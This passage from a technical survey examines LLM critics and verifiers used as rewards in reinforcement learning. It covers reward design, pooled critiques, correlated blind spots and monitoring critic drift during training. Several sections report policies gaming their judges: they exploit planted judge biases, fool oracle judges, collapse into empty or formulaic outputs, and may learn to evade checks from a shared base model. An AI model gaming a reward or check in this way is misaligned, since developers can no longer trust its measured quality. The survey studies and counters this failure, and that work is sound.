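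Raising the penalty for staying wrong from 0 to 0.1 increased corrections, but raising it to 0.4 reduced them and made the model give up more right answers. The comments in this study were general prompts to reconsider and made no specific claims about the answer. A model that keeps a right answer when asked "are you sure?" might still accept a detailed but false complaint, such as the one about dots in the file path.

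### Reward for true complaints

None of the rewards based on verdicts or revisions checks whether a complaint is true. DeepSeekMath-V2's critic of mathematical proofs had this weakness at first, as the opening section mentioned. Its reward for predicting a score $s'$ when the experts gave $s$ was

$$R_{\text{score}} = 1 - |s' - s|$$

If the experts gave a proof 0 for a fatal gap in its third step, a critic earns the full reward for also giving 0, even if it attributes the score to an invented error in the fifth step.

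Shao and colleagues therefore trained a second model to check the critiques. Mathematical experts rated a set of critiques, and the second model learned to predict their ratings. A critique gets 0 if all the flaws it reports are invented and 0.5 if only some are. It gets 1 if every reported flaw is real, the wording is accurate and the score fits the flaws. The critic's new reward was

$$R_{\text{format}} \times R_{\text{score}} \times R_{\text{meta}}$$

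where $R_{\text{format}}$ checks that the critique has the required layout and $R_{\text{meta}}$ is the second model's rating. Because the terms are multiplied, a correct score no longer earns anything if all the reasons are invented.

The critic gave better reasons, with the average rating of its critiques rising from 0.85 to 0.96, and it predicted the experts' scores for the proofs as accurately as before. However, the model that supplied the reward also produced these ratings, so part of the improvement may come from the critic learning what that model accepts.

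The check covers only the flaws a critique reports. The second model is instructed to accept a critique that finds no errors, even if the proof contains obvious ones. The score partly protects against this, because if the critic calls a fatally flawed proof perfect, $R_{\text{score}}$ is 0 and so is the whole reward.

But the critic loses no reward by leaving out some of the errors. If a proof has two fatal gaps, a critique that reports one of them and gives a score of 0 earns the full reward. Adding a second complaint with a 90% chance of being true lowers the expected rating to 0.95, because a false complaint would halve it. The reward therefore encourages the critic to stop once it has found enough to justify the score. This does little harm when only the score is used to train the model that writes the proofs, but a person or model that revises the proof from the critique would fix one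 gap and leave the other. A developer who needs complete critiques could plant errors in proofs and add a reward for each one the critic reports.

### Effects of each choice

| Choice | Missed errors | Hallucinated flaws | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plant bugs that a critic sometimes misses | Fewer, though kinds rarely planted may still escape | Probably less effect | McAleese and colleagues: critics without planted bugs did far worse, but no figures |
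| Train verdicts mostly on wrong answers | Almost none | Nearly every sound answer flagged | Yang and colleagues: collapse with 75% wrong answers |
| Balance right and wrong answers | More than if the critic flags everything | Far fewer | Yang and colleagues: balancing ended the collapse |
| Reward human ratings | Fewer planted bugs missed, but less comprehensive on natural ones | Fewer | McAleese and colleagues: the ChatGPT model used for comparison had more training |
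| Reward a correct revision | More | Fewer false alarms, but invented reasons can still earn a reward | Xi and colleagues; estimates from Xie and colleagues' scores |
| Reward mainly corrections (1, 0.2, 0) | Fewer | More false alarms | Xi and colleagues: training on school mathematics |
| Reward verdicts first, then revisions as well | Fewer | Fewer false alarms; truth of complaints not tested | Xi and colleagues: verdict accuracy on MATH of 83%, against 69% with CTRL's method |
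| Multiply the reward by a check of each complaint | No direct reduction; partial omissions cost nothing | Fewer | Shao and colleagues: average rating up from 0.85 to 0.96, by the checking model's own judgement |

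## Shifting the balance by sampling, search and second checks

Without retraining a critic, a developer can change how often it misses errors and how often it raises false alarms. The developer can choose among several of its critiques, pool them, check each complaint a second time, or change the critic's instructions, thinking time or tools. Some of these changes reduce one kind of mistake only by increasing the other, while others reduce both.

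### Force Sampling Beam Search

McAleese and colleagues built this search for CriticGPT, which critiques an answer by quoting passages from it and commenting on each one. The search makes CriticGPT keep quoting new passages, and the reward model used to train CriticGPT scores the resulting critiques.

1. Open a quotation at the start of the critique, so that the critic has to pick a passage and comment on it. Sample four continuations.
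2. Score the four critiques with the reward model and keep the best two.
3. Remove the ending from each of these two, including a last paragraph that quotes nothing. Open a new quotation in each and sample four continuations.
4. Keep the best two again and continue, for four rounds in total.
5. Among all the critiques from all the rounds, choose the one with the highest value of

$$\text{reward score} + \lambda \times \text{number of quoted passages}$$

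The first round produces four critiques and each later round produces eight, so the last step chooses among 28. The number $\lambda$ is the length modifier, and changing it moves the critic along the tradeoff. Suppose the search has produced these three critiques:

| Quoted passages | Reward score | Total at λ = 0 | Total at λ = 0.2 | Total at λ = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0 | **1.0** | 1.4 | 1.8 |
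| 4 | 0.7 | 0.7 | **1.5** | 2.3 |
| 6 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.3 | **2.5** |

A longer critique is selected if each added passage lowers the reward score by less than $\lambda$. Going from two passages to four lowers the score by 0.15 per added passage, and going from four to six lowers it by 0.30, so the selected critique changes at $\lambda = 0.15$ and $\lambda = 0.30$.

McAleese and colleagues tried four values of the modifier, producing CriticGPT critiques that averaged two, three, four or five passages. On natural bugs, the longer critiques were more comprehensive but contained more hallucinated flaws and nitpicks. Most published CriticGPT results use the four-passage setting.

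The same search did worse with ChatGPT, which had no special training as a critic. It made ChatGPT's critiques more comprehensive, but no setting reached high precision. The search can only choose among the critiques a model writes. ChatGPT's were long, averaging four to seven passages across the four settings, so the search probably had few short, precise ones to choose from.

People can also use the reward score to choose which answers to review. When McAleese and colleagues had contractors re-check "flawless" ChatGPT answers, starting with the highest-scoring critiques made the contractors more likely to find a real problem and reduced hallucinations. But reviewers then reach errors in answers with low-scoring critiques later, or never.

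### Pooling several critiques

A developer can also run the critic several times on the same answer and combine the verdicts. Suppose one pass catches an error with probability 0.5 and raises a false alarm on a sound answer with probability 0.1, and the passes are independent. Four passes all miss the error with probability $0.5^4$, about 6%, so at least one catches it 94% of the time. But all four accept a sound answer with probability $0.9^4$, about 66%, so the chance of at least one false alarm rises to 34%.

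| Rule for flagging an answer | Recall | False alarm rate | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pass objects | 50% | 10% | 0.40 |
| Any of four passes objects | 94% | 34% | 0.59 |
| At least two of four object | 69% | 5% | 0.64 |
| At least three of four object | 31% | 0.4% | 0.31 |
| Any of four makes a complaint that a second check confirms | 91% | 8% | 0.83 |

Requiring two objections results in fewer missed errors and fewer hallucinated flaws than a single pass. Requiring three, a strict majority, lowers recall below that of a single pass, because each pass catches the error only half the time.

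The last row adds a separate call that reads the answer and one complaint, and judges whether the flaw exists. Suppose it confirms 90% of real flaws and 20% of invented ones. Each pass then produces a confirmed real complaint with probability 0.45, or a confirmed false one with probability 0.02, and four passes give

$$1 - 0.55^4 \approx 91\% \qquad\qquad 1 - 0.98^4 \approx 8\%$$

This assumes that the result of each check is independent of the others. If the check always gives the same result for the same bug, it rejects 10% of real bugs no matter how often the critic reports them, and recall is 84%.

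A second check works best when judging a complaint is easier than finding one, as Shao and colleagues observed it to be with mathematical proofs. The developer still has to measure how many true complaints the check removes. *We Fixed the Scorer First, and Cluster Correction Killed Our Own Planted-Defect* (2026) points out that deleting doubtful complaints can raise a reviewer's precision without showing how many of them were real.

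When the verdicts become a reward, the developer can average them instead of applying a rule. Yang and colleagues do something similar to choose among a model's answers. They generate 16 critiques of each answer and score it by the share that judge it correct. If the chosen answer's average score falls below an adjustable threshold, the system declines to answer.

In the example, averaging leaves J at 0.40 but reduces the random variation in the rewards. If half the answers are wrong and the groups are very large, the difference in average advantage between correct and wrong answers rises from 0.87 with one pass to 1.39 with the average of four passes. The any-objection rule gives a difference of 1.24, which rises to 1.66 when the second check is added.

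### Any objection or a majority?

Huang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions*, tested the any-objection rule on proofs from mathematics competitions. Accuracy rose steadily as they added passes, while with majority voting it hardly changed. Their explanation is that a single pass often has only a small chance of detecting a given error. If that chance is 30%, a majority of five passes will detect the error only 16% of the time, but at least one will detect it 83% of the time.

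The rule also rejected more proofs that human graders had marked correct. Huang and colleagues read samples of these rejections to check whether the reported flaws were real.

| Critic | Rejections read | Critical error found | Minor error | Invented or mistaken complaint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 10 | 8 | 0 | 2 |
| GPT-5 | 20 | 9 | 9 | 2 |
| GPT-5-mini | 20 | 10 | 6 | 4 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 20 | 1 | 1 | 18 |

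Many of the stronger critics' apparent false alarms therefore pointed to real errors that the graders had missed. Nearly all of Qwen's were hallucinated flaws, so the any-objection rule is much riskier with a weak critic. The prompt also instructed the critics to accept proofs with only minor, easily fixed problems. Without that instruction, a single minor objection could get a proof rejected.

Majority voting improved the step-by-step labels in *ScalePRM* (Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues, 2025). A model checked each solution 16 times, and the majority verdict on each step became its label. These labels agreed with the researchers' own judgement on 89% of 788 steps, compared with 76% for a single check. Missed errors and false alarms both lower agreement, so a vote can raise it by removing false alarms even if it finds few additional errors.

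Rahman and colleagues then trained a critic on these labels and used its verdicts as the reward for a 7-billion-parameter policy. The policy averaged 47.4% on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 43.9% for a policy rewarded for matching known final answers. They did not try the any-objection rule, so the result does not show that the majority rule works better for training.

In DeepSeekMath-V2, Shao and colleagues start with 64 proofs for each of the hardest competition problems and check each proof 64 times. In each round, they keep the 64 proofs with the highest average scores and revise each one using eight of its critiques, preferring critiques that report a problem. The search stops when a proof passes all 64 checks, or after 16 rounds.

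If 64 checks are independent, an error that each check has only a 5% chance of detecting has a 96% chance of being detected at least once. But if each check wrongly rejects 5% of sound proofs, only 4% of sound proofs pass all 64. Even with a false alarm rate of 1%, only 53% pass. Rejecting a proof after a single failed check therefore requires a critic that almost never reports nonexistent flaws, or a search that can still succeed after discarding many sound proofs.

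Experts graded the best proofs and found that the system had fully solved 20 of the 24 problems from three competitions. Each solved problem had a proof that passed all 64 checks. On the other four, the model usually identified real flaws in its own proofs.

To label proofs for training the critic, Shao and colleagues combine several passes with a second check:

1. The critic writes several critiques of each proof.
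2. A second check reads each critique that reports a problem several times, and a majority decides whether the problem is real.
3. The proof receives the lowest score that any critique gave it, if enough critiques with that score survive the check.
4. If no confirmed problem remains, the proof receives full marks. Unclear cases go to experts or out of the dataset.

This procedure replaced human labelling in the last two rounds of training, and the researchers report that its labels agreed well with expert judgement. For routine evaluation, where they only needed to compare models, they used a majority vote across eight critiques.

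### Errors that every pass misses

The arithmetic above assumes that each pass has an independent chance of catching the error. But a critic can also have 50% recall because it always catches half the errors and never catches the rest.

| Chance that one pass catches an error | Recall, one pass | Recall, any of four passes |
|---|---|---|
| 50% for every error | 50% | 94% |
| 80% for half of the errors, 20% for the rest | 50% | 79% |
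| 100% for half of the errors, 0% for the rest | 50% | 50% |

In the last row, extra passes find nothing new but raise the false alarm rate from 10% to 34%, so J falls from 0.40 to 0.16. If the critic never notices the `startswith` bug, running it a hundred times won't help, and may produce many false complaints about dots in the path.

Real critics fall between these cases. In Dong's study of short Python programs, eight readings raised recall from 10.7% to 30.0%. If the readings had been independent, with an equal chance of catching each defect, recall would have risen to about 60%.

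Han (2026), in *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses*, works out the consequences. Let $\alpha$ be the probability that one pass misses a particular error, and let it vary from error to error. The share of errors that survive $k$ passes is then the average of $\alpha^k$. If a share $p$ of the answers is wrong and there are no false alarms, the share of accepted answers that are wrong is

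$$\frac{p\,\mathrm{E}[\alpha^k]}{p\,\mathrm{E}[\alpha^k] + 1 - p}$$

Suppose half the answers are wrong and a critic misses 30% of errors on average in each pass. If it makes five independent passes, 0.24% of the answers it accepts every time would be wrong. If the results of any two passes over the same error have a correlation of 0.3, the figure is 4.7%, about 20 times as high. Each pass removes the errors that are easiest to notice, so later passes are left with the ones the critic misses most often.

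False alarms can make further passes harmful. Suppose half the answers are wrong and the critic never notices a fifth of the errors. On each pass, it catches each remaining error half the time and wrongly flags 10% of correct answers. After four passes, 28% of the accepted answers are wrong. After 20 passes, 62% are wrong, because most correct answers have been wrongly flagged while the unnoticed errors all remain.

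Han tested the theory only on simulated data, but it suggests that running the critic twice on each of a set of known errors is enough to estimate the correlation, and so to judge how much additional passes would help. The errors should come from the policy, because those are the ones the critic will encounter in training. Han cites a study of 14 open models that missed an average of 64.5% of errors in their own answers but caught the same errors when they were presented as someone else's.

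In *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.5 to find 24 errors that mathematicians had identified in a hard set of research-level proofs. With an ordinary prompt, it found 54% of them in one run, and further runs added almost none. In a separate test on 100 research papers, GPT-5.4 mini missed roughly 40% of the errors that their authors had later corrected, even after eight runs.

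#### Adding a different critic

A critic with different blind spots can find errors that repeated reviews by the same critic miss. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, models reviewed 30 documents and programs written by Claude Opus 4.6. Two fresh reviews by Claude together found 42.7% of the 150 planted errors, while one review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 together found 56.7%.

Part of the gain may come from GPT-5.4 being a stronger reviewer, since the mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4. A review by Gemini 2.5 Flash, a small model from another developer, was no better on its own than another review by Claude. The records of Claude's reviews lack the raw output, which makes the comparison less certain.

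The choice of second model matters because many models make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that two models' errors are more strongly correlated when the models share a developer or base architecture, or when both are accurate. Replacing a critic with a larger model from the same family may therefore improve average recall but still leave flaws that both models miss.

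Checking with a different method can also help. Critics caught the inserted bug about 54% of the time in the 10% of cases where McAleese and colleagues' largest classifier for detecting edited code was most confidently wrong.

Asking the critic to look again in the same conversation is a poor substitute for an independent second review. In *Cross-Context Review* (2026), which used the same 30 documents and programs, a second review in the same session had a precision of 21.0% and a recall of 22.7%, compared with 26.2% and 28.3% for a single review. The second review was not independent because the critic could see its first one.

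### Checking smaller pieces

A critic can read parts of an answer more closely instead of rereading the whole answer. Huang and colleagues have the critic check the whole proof, then each half, then each quarter. The critic sees the full proof every time but judges only the assigned part. Checking stops once it finds an error, so obviously flawed proofs take little compute.

The table compares this with repeated passes over the whole proof. Balanced F1 is high only if the critic both catches most errors and accepts most sound proofs.

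| Method | GPT-5-mini, balanced F1 | Tokens per proof | Qwen3-30B-A3B, balanced F1 | Tokens per proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pass | 0.78 | 2,976 | 0.52 | 3,089 |
| Twelve passes, any objection | 0.87 | 35,676 | 0.77 | 40,667 |
| Whole proof, halves, quarters | 0.85 | 7,147 | 0.79 | 11,680 |

Checking the parts gave about the same accuracy as twelve full passes at 20% to 29% of the cost. Huang and colleagues also used both methods to guide revisions of Gemini 3 Pro's solutions to the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. The score rose from 13 points out of 42 without revision to 17 with twelve full passes and 22 with checking the parts. On one problem, however, both methods lowered the score from 6 to 4.

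An argument near the end of a proof may rely on a definition near the start, so a proof can't always be split cleanly in half. Barkallah and colleagues therefore have a model rewrite the proof as modules, each with its own premises, conclusion and argument. The critic checks one module at a time and takes the earlier results as given. Another model then turns the objections into a verdict, using the level of strictness the developer has described.

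On 200 competition proofs, eight runs of this method and eight runs of an ordinary prompt both found around 90% of the faulty steps, but the modules produced 28% fewer false complaints per proof. On the 24 research-level errors, one run with modules had 66% recall and 77% precision, compared with 54% and 76% for the ordinary prompt. More runs with modules raised recall to 71%, which is only about one more error found.

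### Instructions

The easiest way to shift a critic's balance between missed errors and hallucinated flaws is to change its prompt. Trębacz and colleagues at OpenAI gave their code reviewer a range of guidelines, from reporting only the most critical and certain problems to sharing as many findings as possible. Guidelines that encouraged more findings raised recall and lowered precision, producing a curve much like the one from Force Sampling Beam Search.

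A new prompt may also change how well the critic tells sound answers from flawed ones. One test is to compare it with flagging answers at random. Suppose the old prompt has recall $r$ and false alarm rate $f$, and the new one has false alarm rate $f'$. Flagging some of the passed answers at random until the false alarm rate reaches $f'$ would give a recall of

$$r + (1-r)\,\frac{f'-f}{1-f}$$

The new prompt is useful only if its recall is clearly higher than this. The table applies this test to two prompt changes from earlier sections and to the divided checks of Huang and colleagues. For the divided checks, recall with one pass is calculated from the published F1.

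| Change | Recall | False alarm rate | Recall from random flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra, told to look for what the visible tests do not cover | 30% → 61% | 16% → 37% | 47% |
| GPT-4o on MBPP, told to explain its verdict | 96% → 100% | 36% → 74% | 99% |
| GPT-5-mini, divided checks instead of one pass | 66% → 82% | 8% → 15% | 69% |

The instruction to GPT-5.6 Terra directed it to a place where errors were likely, and it found many more errors than random flagging would have. Asking GPT-4o for an explanation, as *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* did, was hardly better than flagging programs at random. Beating random flagging is only a minimum, so a developer who already has another way to make the critic flag more, such as extra passes, should compare that method with the prompt change at the same false alarm rate.

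### Thinking time

Letting a critic use more tokens can reduce both missed errors and hallucinated flaws, but the evidence is mixed. Trębacz and colleagues varied the token budget of their code reviewer. Even with a small fraction of the tokens used to write the code, the reviewer found a large share of the known serious issues. They report that a larger budget mostly reduced false alarms and improved the reviewer's confidence estimates.

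The known issues were ones that an earlier version of the reviewer had raised and people had confirmed, so the test omits errors that the earlier version always missed and probably makes a small budget look better than it is. When the budget was cut, recall also fell faster on code written by OpenAI's own model than on code written by people. A developer who trains a policy with a critic from the same family should test the budget on the policy's answers.

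In Mahmud's tests on hardware designs, extended thinking did not change the accuracy of Claude Haiku 5.5, but it already classified about 97% of the modules correctly. Huang and colleagues found that GPT-5-mini gained more per token from additional passes over the whole proof or its parts than from longer reasoning.

A critic may need more computation when the policy's answer comes from an extensive search. McAleese and colleagues sampled many solutions to difficult programming problems until they had one that passed the tests and one that failed, then asked contractors to pick the correct one. A single critique of each solution did not significantly help the contractors choose. The researchers suspect that the critic used too little computation compared with the search that produced the solutions.

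### Access to the repository and running code

OpenAI's GPT-5 reviewer missed fewer critical issues and raised fewer false alarms once it could search the repository and run code. Training it specifically for code review improved the results further.

Running code lets the critic confirm or disprove a complaint. Like a labeller, it can disprove its false claim about dots with one call. It can also prove the real bug by creating `/safedir_private/keys.txt` and showing that the file function opens it. But it has to try that path to find the bug, so running code removes invented bugs more reliably than it finds missed ones.

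Tools do not help every model. *SWR-Bench* (2025) compared a plain prompt with an agent that could explore the repository on 1,000 pull requests from popular Python projects. Half of the pull requests contained problems that reviewers had asked the programmers to fix.

| Model and method | Comments per pull request | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, plain prompt | 2.47 | 8.0% | 21.3% |
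| Gemini 2.5 Pro, with tools | 1.80 | 9.9% | 19.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, plain prompt | 1.35 | 9.9% | 14.3% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with tools | 2.55 | 8.3% | 22.7% |

Precision is low throughout, partly because the list of real problems is incomplete, so a valid comment can be counted as false. With tools, Gemini commented less, became more precise and missed more problems, while Claude commented more, became less precise and missed fewer. For these two models, the tools mainly changed how much they reported. OpenAI's reviewers used the same kind of tool access to reduce both missed problems and false ones, perhaps because they were newer and the best of them was trained for the task.

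## Checking the critic while training runs

A critic's measured error rates become outdated as training changes the policy's answers. Training teaches the policy to avoid the errors that the critic flags but not the ones it misses, so the missed kinds make up a growing share of the remaining errors.

The critic from an earlier example catches 90% of file functions with no path check but only 10% of those with the `startswith` bug. If 80 of 100 wrong functions have no check and 20 have the bug, it catches 74 of them. If training then removes nine-tenths of the functions with no check and leaves the bug as common as before, the critic catches about 9 of the remaining 28 errors, a recall of 33%. A developer who assumed recall was still 74% would expect about 7 missed errors, but there would be about 19.

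### Stronger models make errors that are harder to catch

In *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025), 15 models solved problems and then judged one another's answers without a reference solution. Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong mathematics answers from Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, but only 17% of those from the much stronger Qwen3-32B. Even with no false alarms, its J as a critic of the stronger model's answers would be only 0.17.

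Both figures come from problems that every model had answered wrongly at least once, so the drop isn't simply due to strong models failing on harder problems. Weak models often contradict themselves or make visible slips, while a strong model is more likely to overlook a case early and then reason consistently from the mistake. The judges also accepted slightly more of the correct answers from stronger models, so a developer who tracked only false alarms would have thought the judges were improving.

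Gupta and Joshi cite the fall in recall from 0.68 to 0.17 as evidence that error rates drift, but they note that it comes from outside reinforcement learning. It compares two finished models, not one policy before and after training. A single run usually improves a policy by less than the gap between these two models, so recall might fall less. But training also pushes the policy towards whatever its own critic accepts, which could make recall fall further.

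In *No More Stale Feedback*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) examined whether the causes of agents' failures change during training. They trained agents to shop on a simulated website, do household tasks, run science experiments and answer questions by searching. They collected failed attempts from early, middle and late in training, and had Gemini 2.5 Pro describe why each one failed. The most common causes changed in all four environments, although some persisted in the household and science tasks.

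In their method, the policy attempts a task, reads the critic's feedback and tries again. The critic normally trains alongside the policy, but the researchers froze it in one comparison. The table shows the scores for Qwen3-4B.

| Training | WebShop (shopping) | ALFWorld (household) | SciWorld (science) | DeepSearch (questions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No critic | 82.4 | 87.5 | 79.1 | 33.3 |
| Frozen critic | 83.6 | 85.8 | 68.6 | 40.3 |
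| Critic trained with the policy | 90.0 | 91.3 | 82.9 | 47.3 |

Freezing the critic lowered the average score by 8.3 points. The paper reports 9.25, which does not match its own scores. In two environments, the frozen critic was worse than no critic. Staleness may not explain the whole loss, because the frozen critic also never learned to write useful feedback. On the shopping task, the policy with the frozen critic did well early in training but then improved more slowly and fell behind, which is a clearer sign of staleness.

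### Measuring both error rates during a run

Gupta and Joshi recommend tracking an oracle score alongside the training reward, and measuring both error rates on the policy's own answers at the start and end of training. Egashira and colleagues could do this at every step because an exact checker for arithmetic takes almost no compute. They scored the 256 answers the policy had just produced for training, so they didn't need to generate more.

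When the oracle is a person or a slow test, a developer has to use samples:

1. Save the policy's latest answers together with the critic's verdicts.
2. Draw one random sample from the flagged answers and another from the answers that passed.
3. Have the oracle judge both samples without access to the critiques.
4. Scale each result up to the group it came from, then calculate recall and the false alarm rate.

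Suppose the policy writes 10,000 answers at each of two points in training, and the oracle checks 200 flagged answers and 400 passed ones each time.

| | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Answers flagged | 1,500 | 300 |
| Flawed answers in the flagged sample | 120 of 200 | 60 of 200 |
| Flawed answers in the passed sample | 20 of 400 | 20 of 400 |
| Estimated errors caught | 900 | 90 |
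| Estimated errors missed | 425 | 485 |
| Recall | 68% | 16% |
| False alarm rate | 7% | 2% |
| Average reward | 85.0% | 97.0% |
| Correct answers, by the oracle | 86.8% | 94.3% |

The policy improved, but by less than the reward suggests. The critic flagged 80% fewer answers, but the number of flawed answers fell by only 57%. A developer who inspected only flagged answers would have found none of the 485 missed errors.

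The passed sample needs to be larger because errors in it are rare. Finding 20 errors in 400 answers means the true rate is probably between 3% and 8%. Considering only that uncertainty, recall was between 58% and 77% at the start and between 11% and 23% at the end. These ranges are precise enough to show that the critic no longer works well on this policy's answers.

Comparing the average reward with the oracle score is cheaper but can hide a problem, because

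$$\text{average reward} - \text{oracle score} = \frac{\text{missed errors} - \text{false alarms}}{\text{number of answers}}$$

If a critic misses 300 errors and raises 300 false alarms, the mistakes cancel out and the two scores match. A developer therefore needs both error rates as well as the gap between the scores.

Measuring the critic only at the start and end of training may reveal a problem too late to save the run. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which researchers planted eight biases in model judges. Policies learned to exploit six of them, after 68 to 478 steps. The oracle should also be hard for the policy to fool. In another study they cite, policies trained against reasoning judges learned to produce answers that also fooled the stronger judge meant to provide the true score.

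### Signs of trouble

The clearest warning is a reward that keeps rising while the oracle score stays flat or falls. In the studies that Gupta and Joshi survey, this began around step 250 on a logic task and around step 450 when a model judged mathematics answers. In another run, which used the policy's own majority answers as the answer key, the share of correct rewards fell from about 80% to 48% within roughly 260 steps while the average reward kept rising.

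Another warning sign is complaints falling faster than errors, as in the table above. Complaints also fall when the policy is really improving, so the developer has to keep checking samples of the answers the critic passed.

A phrase or format may also spread through the policy's answers. In one experiment, the judge accepted answers that only looked like the start of some reasoning, and 94% of the policy's outputs became "Thought Process:". In another, five of ten runs collapsed, mostly because the policy had learned to submit empty answers. A developer can catch such changes by comparing the most common phrases, formats and lengths with those from the start of training.

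A common phrase may reflect a good habit the model has learned, so its frequency alone doesn't prove there is a problem. The developer can rewrite some answers without the phrase, keep the content the same, and have the critic score them again. If the scores drop, the critic was rewarding the wording. Gupta and Joshi cite a policy that lost 43% of its reward gain when researchers rephrased its answers.

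Average accuracy can hide damage as well. In one study, three models trained on their own majority answers lost the ability to solve 21.6% of the problems and learned to solve only 0.7% more, yet their average accuracy on a single attempt held steady or rose. Scoring each type of task separately would make such losses easier to find.

### Repairing the tests before training

A developer can find some weak points before training begins. For the weak-test-suite experiment described earlier, Zhang first had the untrained model write 16 programs for each task and ran them on both the original and extra tests. Zhang then calculated what share of the programs that passed the original tests failed the extra ones.

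This audit marked 77 of the 250 training tasks as leaky. During training, 45.9% of the rewarded programs on those tasks failed the extra tests, compared with 2.1% on the other tasks. The audit's ranking of tasks also closely matched their ranking by wrongly rewarded programs during training, with a correlation of 0.80.

The problem was concentrated in a few tasks. From how the wrongly rewarded programs were distributed, Zhang estimates that repairing the 18 worst test suites would remove about half of them. Zhang did not train a policy with the repaired suites. Some of the 18 also rank high because of faults in the extra tests, so a repair would have to cover both sets of tests.

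Sixteen samples are too few to rule out weak tests on a task. Programs written during training later exposed weak tests on 74 tasks where the audit had found no problems. The audit had a median of 14 passing programs for these tasks. If 5% of the passing programs for a task are wrong, a sample of 14 has a 49% chance of containing no wrong programs.

New tests can introduce false alarms. Gupta and Joshi report that 61.9% of the tests a model wrote to repair weak test suites were defective and rejected the reference solution. A procedure that ran each repair before accepting it fixed 9 of 11 vulnerable tasks for $3.60.

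The same audit works for a critic, with the oracle replacing the extra tests. A critic tends to miss the same kind of error on many tasks, so the developer should group missed errors by kind as well as by task. One new test for path checks could then cover every task that involves restricted files.

### Trusted checks during training

Egashira and colleagues used a faulty checker for most training steps and switched to an exact one at regular intervals to test whether this could rescue the training.

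Using the exact checker once every 10 steps kept accuracy improving, though more slowly, where it would otherwise have plateaued. With the checker that accepted any answer containing "python", training still collapsed on this schedule, only slightly later. Preventing the collapse took an exact check every 2 steps.

In a run of 500 steps with 256 answers per step, checking all the answers at every tenth step takes 12,800 trusted judgements, and checking them at every second step takes 64,000. People could not realistically provide 64,000, so a developer who finds a collapse under way should repair or replace the critic.

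In most cases, the policies kept the behavior the faulty checker rewarded and learned to combine it with correct arithmetic. The faulty checker then accepted everything, so every advantage was zero on the steps it graded, and the policies learned only from the exact checks. If the developer stopped those checks, nothing in training would keep the policies accurate.

Trusted checks can also be reserved for answers on which the critic's repeated judgements disagree. In *Verify Less, Evolve More*, a critic judged 16 times whether each proposed change to a machine-learning program would improve it. If at most three judgements disagreed with the majority, the majority decided the reward. Otherwise, the researchers ran the experiment. With a budget of 10,000 experiments, this allowed about 110 training steps instead of 40, and the smaller policy's final score rose from 19.6 to 25.2.

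On a fixed test set, this rule sent about 30% of proposals to a real experiment and caught about 70% of the critic's mistakes. The critic's judgements mostly agreed on the mistakes that the rule missed. If the critic is wrong on a third of all proposals, roughly one in seven of the rewards it gives without an experiment is wrong. A policy can learn to exploit these consistent mistakes, so a developer should also use some trusted checks on a random sample of the critic's confident verdicts.

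### Retraining the critic on new answers

When the critic's recall falls, the answers whose errors it now misses are the most important to train it on and also the hardest to label. Shao and colleagues faced this problem with DeepSeekMath-V2, because the proof writer made subtler errors as it improved, and the critic often missed them on a single pass.

At first, mathematical experts scored the proofs. The researchers then gave the experts several critiques of each proof to speed up the work, and finally automated the labelling. The automatic procedure, described earlier, combines many passes with a second check, so it can label a proof correctly even when the critic usually misses the flaw. Training on that label teaches the critic to catch the flaw more often.

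A flawed proof gets full marks if no pass finds the error, or if the second check wrongly rejects every report of it. If the critic reads each proof 16 times, an error it notices 5% of the time has a 44% chance of being missed every time. The critic then earns a reward for calling the flawed proof correct, and may become even less likely to notice that kind of error in the next round.

More passes help only with errors that the critic sometimes detects. A developer who uses this method should have experts read a random sample of the proofs that received full marks, without seeing the critiques, because the undetected errors will be in those proofs.

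Li and colleagues avoid labels by rewarding the critic for how much its feedback improves the policy's score. If the score rises from $s_o$ to $s_r$, the critic earns

$$\ln\left(\frac{1 - s_o + 0.1}{1 - s_r + 0.1}\right)$$

The critic's reward is 0.29 for an improvement from 0.90 to 0.95, but only 0.05 for one from 0.10 to 0.15. This keeps the critic looking for small faults after the obvious ones are gone. When the reward was just the size of the improvement, the shopping score was 86.7 instead of 90.0. But the critic and the policy both learn from the same external score, so a mistake in that score distorts the training of both.

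Retraining can also make a critic worse if the mix of answers changes. *Verify Less, Evolve More* updated critics during a search for better programs, and rewarding correct predictions improved the results in only four of eight comparisons. The paper suggests that as a program improves, fewer changes help, so a critic can be right most of the time by always predicting failure. When a policy rarely makes mistakes, its critic can instead be rewarded for approving everything. Giving sound and flawed answers equal weight, as described earlier, removes this incentive.

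### When the critic and the policy share a base model

Developers often build the critic and the policy from the same model. In DeepSeekMath-V2, each round trains the critic first and then starts the proof writer from the critic's weights. OpenAI's code reviewer and code writer are also the same underlying model. If that model wrongly treats `startswith` as a safe way to check a path, the policy will write the bug and the critic will probably approve it.

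Trębacz and colleagues looked for signs of this problem by comparing the reviewer's comments on code written by OpenAI's Codex model with its comments on code written by people. The reviewer commented on 36% of the pull requests that Codex wrote alone. Authors changed the code after 46% of those comments, compared with 53% for human-written pull requests. The researchers conclude that the reviewer remains similarly effective on model-written code, but acknowledge they have no clean way to measure whether the model is learning to avoid its own checks.

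These percentages cover only the comments the reviewer made. A bug that both the writer and the reviewer overlook produces no comment, so shared blind spots could grow without changing either figure. Recall is more informative, and the reviewer consistently found more of the known bugs in human-written code than in Codex's. Even this test leaves out bugs that a previous version of the reviewer always missed.

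Using a different model as the critic may not solve the problem. In an exploratory test, Zhang had two large models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and MiMo-v2.5-Pro, judge programs that had passed the weak tests. Zhang measured how often each judge rated a correct program above a wrong one, where guessing would score 50%. The judges scored 89% and 79% on programs from a small model, but only 62% and 64% on their own programs.

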